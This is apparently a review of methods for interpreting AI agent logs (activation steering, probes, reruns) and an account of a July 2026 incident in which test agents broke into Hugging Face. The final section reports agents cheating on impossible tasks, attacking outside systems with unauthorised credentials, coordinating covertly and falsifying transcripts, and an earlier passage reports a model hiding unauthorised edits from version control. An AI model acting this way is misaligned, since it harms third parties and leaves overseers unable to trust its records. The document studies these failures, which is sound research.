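| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The range in the abstract is 7% to 79%. As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it flipped no decisions. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not only its size.

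This is good evidence that the direction can influence tool calls. It is weaker evidence that the models had decided whether to call a tool before reasoning, because the researchers computed the vector from that early position but applied it while the model processed the prompt and throughout generation. The steering could have affected the reasoning or the final choice. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned first. On When2Call, for example, steering flipped 62% of decisions towards a call with reasoning enabled and 29% without it. That fits with part of the effect passing through the reasoning, although steering is also applied to more tokens when the output is longer.

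In one example of a flipped decision, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music. With steering, the model notes the mismatch in its reasoning, suggests that the user may want the volume tool anyway, and sets the volume to 100. Someone reading the log would see a bad argument for the tool call, followed by the call itself, but no sign of the steering.

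GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the changes into six categories. Counting only cases where both judges agreed, the steered model invented supporting facts or dismissed a constraint with a weak argument in 156 of the 161 decisions that flipped towards a call, but in only 4 of the 88 that flipped away from one. In the other 84, it argued fluently for the new action 23 times and hedged at length or wavered 61 times.

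The claim that models rationalise a flipped decision therefore rests mostly on the added calls. In those cases the unsteered model had not called a tool, often because no tool fitted or information was missing, so the steered model almost had to make something up to justify a call. The judges also knew which response had been steered and in which direction, and this may have influenced their choice of category. Finally, the text alone can't establish that the decision came before the reasoning, as "rationalisation" suggests. The reasoning appears before the call, so the invented facts may have helped to cause it.

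### A decision that shows only at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found a different pattern for a similar choice. Their model reads part of a synthetic conversation among several people and then either speaks or stays silent. Only about 13% of the roughly 173,000 decision points are ones where speaking is appropriate, for example because the group has accepted a false statement.

The main model, Qwen3-8B, can run with or without reasoning. When it ran with reasoning, a probe on its activations just before the reasoning began predicted the tool-call decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added very little. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 only at the end.

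Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a copy of the model to output the decision directly. At the same position in the prompt, with reasoning switched off, a probe of this copy had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. The probe's score is about what one should expect, because the model computes its next token from that position and the next token is the decision. Comparing the copy with the original model also can't separate the effects of the extra training from those of removing the reasoning. The original model without reasoning would be the natural control, but it is little use because it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

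The rise to 0.976 may also have a simple explanation. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have written that the group needs a correction, and a probe could read the decision from that text. The text classifier was given only the conversation, so its results don't rule this out. Mendi and Bent warn about the same problem with probes for the model's stated reasons. In a separate test, they altered the reasoning and found that its content had a modest effect on the decision. This is better evidence that the reasoning contributes to the decision.

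### Task, training or baseline?

| What the probe predicted | Position | AUROC | AUROC from the prompt's words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call, two reasoning models | Before reasoning | Above 0.90 | Not reported |
| Speaking, Qwen3-8B with reasoning | Before reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Speaking, Qwen3-8B with reasoning | End of reasoning | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| Speaking, fine-tuned copy without reasoning | End of prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

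The tool-call result is hard to interpret without a text baseline. But the missing baseline can't explain why one study found more than 0.90 before reasoning and the other found 0.664, because neither number depends on it.

The task probably explains much of that difference. Whether a listed tool fits a request is often obvious from the prompt, but it is hard to predict from the words of a conversation whether Qwen3-8B will speak. Mendi and Bent also removed some easy cues. Many of their examples of silence came from ordinary background dialogue, while their examples of speaking came from specially built scenarios, so a probe trained on the mixture could learn to recognize the source. They therefore compared examples within one type of scenario at a time, which lowered the early score to about that of the text classifier. On complete conversations they did find a modest early signal beyond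 the text, so the result depends on the form of the input even for this task.

Training may matter as well. Qwen3 models are already trained to make tool calls in a fixed format, but their developers had less obvious reason to train them on when to join a conversation. The fine-tuned copy shows that a model can represent this decision before producing any text, even when the wording of the prompt predicts it poorly. A fair test would run the same models on both tasks, with the same text baseline and the same controls for the source of the examples. Until someone does this, we can't conclude whether reasoning models in general decide before they reason.

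### A default to call a tool, and how a request suppresses it

*Why2Speak* and *Therefore I am. I Think* mostly examine when a decision becomes readable. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) traced how a decision forms inside Qwen3-8B. They turned off the model's reasoning, so the first token it generated showed whether it was starting a tool call.

The researchers built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differ only in one verb. Both prompts in a pair have the same scaffold, which is the paper's term for the role instructions, the description of the tool and a template for the format of a call. "Write the function body" leads to a call to a file-writing tool, while "discuss the function body" leads to a text reply. They kept only pairs that showed this contrast, used 300 to find the mechanism and held back 200 to test it.

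The scaffold gives the model a strong tendency to call a tool. Gong and colleagues measured the average probability that the first token opens a call, using neutral verbs such as "handle" and analysis verbs such as "discuss":

| Parts of the scaffold in the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and format template | 95% | 41% |
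| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Role and tool description | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |

With only the format template, the model almost always opens a tool call, whatever verb the request uses. With the tool description, its decision depends much more on the request. Without the template, it almost never opens a call, but this result needs some caution because the template also supplies the format for writing one. The tendency to open a call also depends on having a task, since greetings and unrelated questions led to no calls.

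The same verb can have opposite effects depending on the tool. "Review" led to a call in 4% of prompts when the tool wrote files, but in 100% when the tool submitted reviews. A log reader therefore needs the list of available tools to interpret a call, or the lack of one.

To find where the verb takes effect, the researchers used activation patching, copying activations from a "write" run into the matching "discuss" run. Copying the layer 24 activation at the last prompt position produced a tool call for every held-out "discuss" prompt. The average difference between the two kinds of run at that point is the *tool-call vector*. Adding it once at that position turned all the text replies into calls, and subtracting it turned all the calls into text replies.

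The vector mostly reflects suppression of tool calls in the "discuss" runs. Gong and colleagues broke the computation in layers 20 to 23 into *features*, patterns that respond to certain kinds of input and push the activation in a certain direction. Features more active for analysis verbs contributed nearly twice as much to the difference as features more active for execution verbs, and many of the analysis features pushed against a call. When the researchers switched off five of the strongest such features, the share of analysis prompts that led to a call rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they switched off random features in the same layers instead, the share was 2.5%. Even with the five features off, the model still replied in text about three-quarters of the time, so other components must also contribute to the suppression.

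This account suggests that some logged tool calls in these prompts could occur simply because nothing in the request suppressed a tendency that the scaffold had created. Such a call would not show that the model judged the tool necessary.

### What the interventions establish

The tool-call vector also worked outside the coding prompts. After the researchers adjusted its length for each domain, it switched every decision in tests with web search, database queries and email. They then used the original vector in multi-turn customer service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, while subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same length switched at most 1.5%. Similar vectors worked in six other models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, though less reliably in some.

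These results are strong evidence that many different requests affect the call through a shared internal state. They don't show that every call depends on that state, since the model still made nearly two-thirds of the calls in the customer service conversations after the subtraction. The researchers also tested only whether the model started a call, not whether it chose the right tool or gave it valid arguments. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies the choice among listed tools, a separate decision that can also go wrong.

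Gong and colleagues' timing results show why a successful probe may be detecting the prompt's wording rather than the model's decision. A probe could distinguish "write" prompts from "discuss" prompts by layer 1, with an AUROC above 0.9. But layer 24 was the earliest layer tested at which a vector could both start and stop every tool call. At layer 22, subtracting a vector fitted at that layer left 45.7% of calls in place. The early probe probably detected the verb in the prompt, long before the model had decided whether to call the tool.

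A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a task needed a tool, not whether the model would call one. Their AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models. With a prompt to reason before acting, Llama-3.1-8B's tool-calling score fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, but the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.9. An auditor who took the probe's output as the model's decision would often have predicted the wrong action. Whether a tool is needed is a property of the task, so this probe's output may also partly reflect the content of the prompt.

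Steering can also put a model into a state that it would never reach without it. That seems unlikely in Gong and colleagues' coding tests, where adding the vector raised the average score for opening a call from 25.1 to 32.5, almost the same as the 32.3 for prompts that led to a call naturally. Esakkiraja and colleagues, however, had to add 12 to 30 times the average difference between the two groups to reach their highest flip rates. Results from activations that far outside their usual range may still identify a direction that influences calls, but they are a poor guide to ordinary runs.

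On requests without an explicit action verb, random vectors 1.5 times as long as the tool-call vector also stopped between 5% and 74% of calls, depending on the model. The tool-call vector stopped more calls in every model, but because random vectors can stop as many as 74%, a stopped call is weak evidence unless researchers compare the tool-call vector's effect with that of random vectors.

A better test of whether models decide before reasoning would combine the two designs. Researchers could add the vector once, at its natural size, just before the reasoning starts, and then let the model reason without further intervention. If the decision still flipped, the early state would have a causal effect that lasts through the reasoning. Otherwise, the early signal might be only an initial tendency that reasoning can change.

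### When the explanation differs from the traced computation

A model's explanation can fail to match its computation, even for a simple sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced parts of the model with more interpretable features, mapped how these influenced one another and the answer, and tested such maps by changing features inside the model. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit from 6 and 9, and together they gave 95.

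When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers had traced a different procedure. The model has seen many people explain the school method, so it can produce that explanation without access to its own computation. A log would contain a correct answer and a sensible explanation, but no sign that they had different origins.

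The example shows convincingly that a plausible explanation can be wrong about the computation, but it covers only one small calculation, and the tracing method relies on an approximation of the model. It doesn't show how often this happens when agents explain their tool calls.

### Internal readings of logged episodes

AI companies have begun to use such methods on the logs of their own agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes several of them as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on monitoring activations across training transcripts and on overly aggressive actions.

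One of these methods is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most. According to hugobowne's summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, an automated system flagged Mythos Preview transcripts in which chosen features reached the 99th percentile of activation. In one transcript, the model proposed emptying some files as a workaround instead of deleting them. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest".

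Anthropic measured how strongly a feature was active at particular words in a transcript. This measurement adds little to the log if the model had already written "dishonest", because the feature may respond to the word wherever it occurs. It also doesn't establish that the model felt guilt. The measurement would be more informative if the feature were also active in similar workarounds where no such words appeared, and inactive when the model discussed someone else's dishonesty.

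In another episode, the model found a way to edit files without permission, then altered the version control system so that the edits wouldn't appear in the change history. In *Agentic AI*, kenhuangus quotes the card as reporting that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active even where the written reasoning gave no explicit sign of them. This is evidence that the written reasoning was incomplete. But the commands themselves hid changes, so the features may represent what the commands do rather than an aim that led the model to issue them.

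Anthropic found these transcripts by flagging feature readings above a threshold. If the threshold was set from the same collection of transcripts, about 1% of each feature's readings will exceed it even when nothing is wrong. The misconduct in some flagged transcripts shows that the system can find misconduct, but not how often its flags are right or how much misconduct it misses. Measuring that would require calibrating the system against human labels, as with any other log reader.

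## Rerunning an agent from a logged step to test what caused what

Developers can restart an agent from a point in its log, change one thing, such as a message, a plan or a tool result, and see whether the agent then behaves differently. The test requires only that they can restart the agent from that point. They don't need access to the model's parameters, as they would to probe its activations, so they can also test models that they reach over the internet.

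A log alone can't show what caused what, because the order of events doesn't show which events depended on which. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, therefore store the order of events separately from a graph of their dependencies. Each link in the graph runs from an earlier event to a later one, but an earlier event need not be linked to a later one. Even a correct link from an event to a model call shows only that information from the event reached the model, not that the model would have acted differently without it.

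### Estimating the effect of a step

In an invented run, an agent that handles refunds reads an outdated policy at step 4 and refunds the wrong amount at step 9. To test whether the old policy caused the mistake, a developer restores the state before step 4, supplies the current policy instead, and lets the agent continue 20 times. It refunds the right amount in 14 of these reruns. As a control, the developer restores the same state 20 more times and supplies the old policy again. The agent now gets the amount right in 6 reruns, because it sometimes goes on to find the current policy itself. The estimated effect is the difference between the two success rates:

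14/20 − 6/20 = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

Its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) = 0.145

The 95% interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.145, or about 0.12 to 0.68. The old policy very probably contributed to the mistake, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

A single rerun would be much weaker evidence. If the true success rates are 70% with the current policy and 30% with the old one, one success with the current policy could easily be luck, since the agent sometimes succeeds with the old one too. Even with one rerun of each kind, there is a 49% chance that only the edited run succeeds, a 9% chance that only the control succeeds, and a 42% chance that both have the same result.

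*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this difference to score how well language models diagnose failed runs. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer. A second model reads a failed run, picks one step, and proposes a replacement action. The researchers then continue the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. Across 62 failures, replacements proposed by Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63).

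Without the control, such scores would be too high. When the researchers repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They had selected these failures partly because restarts from the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, rarely succeeded (3.5% on average). The chance of recovery therefore seems to depend on where the rerun starts, so the control should start at the same step as the edit.

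### Testing a suspected mistake

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reruns to test a language model's guesses, based on the log, about why a run failed. The system divides the failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, the model names a suspected mistake, then rewrites either the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent. The system keeps everything before the rewritten message and reruns the rest three times.

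A suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It is refuted if fewer than two succeed and at least two follow the edit but get no more than 20% further through the task. Ma and colleagues tested 234 edits to runs of the Magentic-One system on web and general-assistant tasks. They validated 49 suspicions, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. Edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the two harder sets of tasks and 27.5% of the time on the easier one. Edited runs of a different agent system, which solved mathematics problems, succeeded 49.0% of the time.

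Ma and colleagues compare their edits with two methods of self-correction, but not with reruns that keep the original message. Some suspicions may therefore have been validated by luck. If an agent would recover in 20% of reruns without any edit, at least two of three reruns would succeed about 10% of the time, and the suspicion would count as validated even though the edit did nothing. Depending on the tasks, 15% to 35% of suspicions were validated, so luck could account for a noticeable part of that share.

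A failed edit can refute the diagnosis, or it can be inconclusive because the agent was unable to carry out the new instruction. In one run, the model suspected that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file didn't help, so something else had caused the failure. In another run, the edited instruction told the browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers added a tool for scrolling to the end and improved the handling of PDF files, edits repaired three runs that had been inconclusive.

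### Searching every step for the decisive one

Reruns can also replace human judgement when researchers label logs. The people who labelled Who&When had to imagine whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by rerunning the agent. A model receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction to one step at a time, and a program reruns everything after that step, until a rerun succeeds. The step corrected in that rerun gets the label "decisive".

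The published procedure reruns each corrected step once, so a lucky success at a harmless early step ends the search, and the resulting error always places the mistake too early in the run. If ten harmless steps come before the real mistake and each rerun has a 5% chance of succeeding anyway, the search will stop too early about 40% of the time. Requiring a second success would make this much rarer, because the chance of two lucky successes in a row at any one step is only 0.25%. *VERSE* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts a repair only if a second replay also solves the task.

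AgenTracer also creates labels from successful runs. It corrupts one action, reruns the rest of the run, and labels the corrupted step as decisive if the run fails. This assumes that the run would have succeeded again without the corruption, which may be false. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs of other agent systems three times each without corrupting any actions, 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

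Zhang and colleagues used the two methods to produce more than 2,000 labelled runs, then trained a small model on them to find decisive steps. The model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Since people assigned the labels in Who&When, this suggests that the labels from reruns contain real information despite their errors.

### Holding the earlier events fixed

If someone reruns a whole task after an edit, the agent may take a different path before it reaches the edited step. Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to prevent this. While the agents work, SymTrace records every request to a model or tool, along with the response. To replay the run, it restarts the agent system and checks each new request against the record. It returns the recorded response if they match and stops if they don't. At the chosen step, it switches back to live models and tools.

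The researchers reran 536 failures from three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure 67.97% of the time, while replays that reused the first recorded events did so 80.78% of the time. The improvement was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three events, as most did, and about 26 points when it reused nine or more. All runs used a temperature of zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token but didn't make the agents' runs repeatable.

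Luan and colleagues then compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole task | 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the agents reflect on their answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with matching advice | 1 | 20.15% |

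Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again, which suggests that their successes came mostly from chance. The last method clearly did better than trying again, but it differs from a random intervention in both the choice of step and the advice. As Luan and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

A rerun may succeed even though the original fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the pages the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. In a complete rerun, the agents didn't find the data either, but they gave the accepted answer, 30%, and stated that they had relied on general weather patterns. An analyst who looked only at the outcome would think the rerun had fixed the retrieval problem.

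### Restoring the state

All of these methods assume that the restored run is in the same state that the original had reached. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this assumption with 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code without calling a model, then compared the printed output, database changes and test results with the originals. With the original settings, 42 runs matched on all three. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

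Much of that gap came from differences in the text the apps printed, especially the expiry times of login tokens. If the comparison leaves out the printed text, the counts are 66 and 70. Such differences are harmless when a program only repeats recorded actions, but a live agent reads the text and might respond to it.

Some differences escaped all three checks. In one run, the agent's code had logged in 20 times. It received 20 different login tokens with the original settings, but the same token every time with the repeated resets. Liu and Lu then added a few actions that logged out with the latest token and tried to add a playlist with the first one. This worked with the original settings because the first token was still valid. With the repeated resets, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the app rejected the request. If a researcher had edited one version and used the other as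 the control, this difference could have looked like an effect of the edit.

Tools with side effects create a more obvious problem. Canale and Soulis restore a state by executing every earlier action again and checking that each result is identical. That is safe in a simulated shop, but with a real mail server it would send every earlier email again. SymTrace returns recorded responses instead of repeating the earlier actions, but actions after the edit run live, so the agent needs a separate copy of any files, databases and accounts it can change.

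The outside world is hard to reproduce in a rerun. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia returned a "too many requests" error for a request that had succeeded in the original run. Running the edited and control versions at about the same time reduces this problem, since a change in a website will usually affect both.

### Edits that the agent would not have made

A rerun measures the effect of the particular edit chosen. In AgenTracer, the analysing model has the correct solution, so its edit may supply knowledge that the agent couldn't have obtained at that step. If the run then succeeds, help at that step would have worked, but the agent didn't necessarily make a mistake there. Canale and Soulis limit such help by discarding or shortening free text in the replacement action, so the diagnosing model can't pass the agent a plan. A similar problem arises when researchers steer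 activations far outside their usual range.

One solution is to have the model write the alternatives itself, instead of inserting sentences as Hao and colleagues did. Suppose an agent writes that the user is in a hurry and then skips the tests. Researchers could cut the reasoning just before that sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare how often the agent skips the tests in continuations that mention the hurry and in those that don't. If the rates are equal, the stated motive probably had little effect, even though it comes right before the action in the log. However, continuations that mention the hurry may also differ in other ways, and the model can return to the same motive later in different words.

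### Several changes that each repair the run

One of Canale and Soulis' failures shows how many answers a rerun can support. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found that the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 diagnosing models proposed these changes:

| Change | Models | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
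|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a corrected email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a corrected email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up one order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With only five reruns, some of these differences could be chance. If a change had no effect, a gap as large as 3 to 0 would occur about 17% of the time, and one as large as 5 to 1 about 5% of the time. But if the first lookup does help, there are at least two steps where a single change can make the run succeed. The two changes also suggest different things about the failure, because the corrected email gives the agent a finished result, while the lookup gives it information it can use to reach the right result itself.

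Canale and Soulis distinguish an effective intervention from a root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and refunds the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed, but the root cause is at step 5. Ma and colleagues found a related problem when they reviewed 29 of the human-labelled runs in Who&When. They considered the label uncertain for 14 runs, 9 of which contained several attempts that could each have its own decisive mistake.

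A run can also contain two independent mistakes, either of which is enough to make it fail. Correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure, so if researchers change one step at a time, neither step would seem to have caused it. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures are of this kind, and 5 of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any of the 13 models. To detect such cases, researchers have to change both steps together as well as each one separately.

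These complications also affect how we score a log reader. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the other models' most common choice of step in 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but it ranked eighth on repairs. The differences between the models' repair scores are too small to establish a ranking. Still, agreeing with other models about where a run went wrong is a different task from repairing it.

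### Taking away the evidence for an action

Reruns can test both mistakes and actions that look well founded. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) study whether agents establish the necessary facts before making changes such as refunds. They call an action supported if every required fact appeared in the task or an earlier tool result and was about the right object. For example, an agent has to look up charge C2 before refunding it, even if it has already found that another charge, C1, was for the same amount.

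A program can check this from the log, but the check doesn't show whether the agent used the facts. The researchers therefore took 43 tasks that called for one action and made a decisive record unavailable. This lowered the chance of acting by 37 to 45 percentage points across three agents, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs without the record. In 22 of the tasks, the researchers also changed the record so that it ruled the action out, which lowered the chance of acting by 55 to 70 points.

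The record clearly influenced the agents on average. But in about half of the tasks, the same agent acted both with and without it. The original log of such a task could show the agent reading the record and then acting, even though it might well have acted anyway. Each agent attempted each task only once without the record, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single task.

In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the log contained a call to the tool that would normally have returned it. Lin and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the agent had noticed the record was missing. But these runs do show that a lookup followed by an action is weak evidence that the lookup justified the action.

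The researchers then kept the record unavailable and varied what else the agents received:

| Agent | Record missing | Relevant tool results supplied | Requester says the record is fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 of 43 acted | 18 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 of 43 acted | 14 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 of 43 acted | 13 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

Surprisingly, reassurance from the requester made the agents act less. The claim may have drawn attention to the missing record, or the agents may have treated it as suspicious, but the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. In another test, adding irrelevant records led the agents to make about one more lookup per run but didn't clearly change how often they acted. More lookups in a log are therefore not good evidence of more caution.

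Lin and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "observable support rather than internal reliance". Support is a relation between an action and the facts available before it, while reliance means that the model's computation used those facts. An agent that reads the record but would have issued the refund anyway has support without relying on it. An agent can also rely on something that doesn't support its action, such as the amount of a different charge.

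Withholding a record shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on it, which brings researchers closer to knowing whether the agent relied on it, but doesn't identify the computation behind the behaviour. An agent that stops when the record is missing may have represented the refund as unjustified, or it may tend to stop after a tool returns nothing useful. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by removing an irrelevant record in the same way. If the agent stops then too, its behaviour depends more on the empty result than on what the record would have established.

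## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: reconstructing agents' conduct and motives

Researchers can rerun an agent only if they can still run its model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI then deactivated the model behind most of the attack, so that even its own researchers could no longer use it. The outside investigators had to infer the agents' motives from the records.

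### The incident

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability.

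The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced with Redwood Research, another research organization. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a system they shared. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which grew rapidly on 11 July. Many runs stopped early the next day, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

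OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. The investigators estimate that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

Hugging Face reported the break-in first. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Until then, the evidence was split between Hugging Face, which had records of the attack, and OpenAI, which had records of the models that carried it out.

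### What each record could show

| Record | Who held it | What it could show | What it could not settle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Hugging Face | Which requests arrived and what they reached | Which agents were behind them, and why |
| Transcripts | OpenAI | Each agent's tool calls, results and written reasoning | What happened on other companies' systems |
| Copy of the message board | OpenAI | What agents told and asked one another | Whether a message was true, or who really wrote it |

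Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent was fairly cautiously exploring what it could do and wasn't trying to break things. Server logs can support that conclusion, because exploring a system and damaging it involve different requests.

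Fortune (2026), which reported Carreira's view, also suggested that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating. Server logs can't settle this, since a request looks the same whatever the agent wrote before sending it, but the transcripts contain direct evidence against the suggestion. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found that agents often described the attack as outside their task, though the investigators checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for such statements. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, but a few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to.

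The copy of the message board has about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The messages were terse and hard to understand on their own. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. The investigators therefore traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, where they could see the reasoning before a message and the reader's response.

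OpenAI made this copy on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they may have been able to delete or change messages. The investigators think this probably did not affect the copy much, because the deletion attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to make more.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent learned the time, for example by checking a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test overrepresents stretches of a run with many known times. Where known times are sparse, it may be unclear which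 of two agents had an idea first, and so which influenced the other.

### How the investigators got their transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data.

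The reconstruction began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. OpenAI had found these 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a reasonable way to document an attack, but it can miss agents that contributed in less obvious ways. It also can't show how many users of the message board stayed out of the attack.

On their second visit, the investigators measured how much of the attack-related activity their transcripts covered. They drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and found the writers of only three of these in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It also checked about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of them. The investigators' first two drafts therefore rested on a minority of the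 relevant activity, which they listed as a limitation.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the board's location. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they held about 1,300 transcripts, the figure in press accounts. The investigators again drew 100 random messages and this time could link 99 to an agent in their collection. They conclude that these agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since its 95% confidence interval starts at about 95%. Many transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, so the investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board.

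The collection represents only the agents that found the board. The 700 attackers are more than half of the board's users but a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the evaluation. The data can't show what these agents would have done if they had never found one another.

The larger collection changed the findings as well as the numbers. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, not a stage of a joint project as they had thought.

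### A language model as the main reader

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many contained millions of tokens. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. In the final version of the analysis, the investigators ran 12 searches over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, and wrote a summary. The investigators also read many messages and passages themselves, but mostly ones the model had picked out.

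METR reports that the model made several errors, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked its work where they could, but they don't report how often each search missed a behaviour or flagged it wrongly. Without such error rates, measured against human labels, readers can't correct the counts these searches produced, including the figure of 700 attackers.

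As with other log readers, false alarms are a particular problem for rare behaviours. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Estimates also depend on how strictly a behaviour is defined. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

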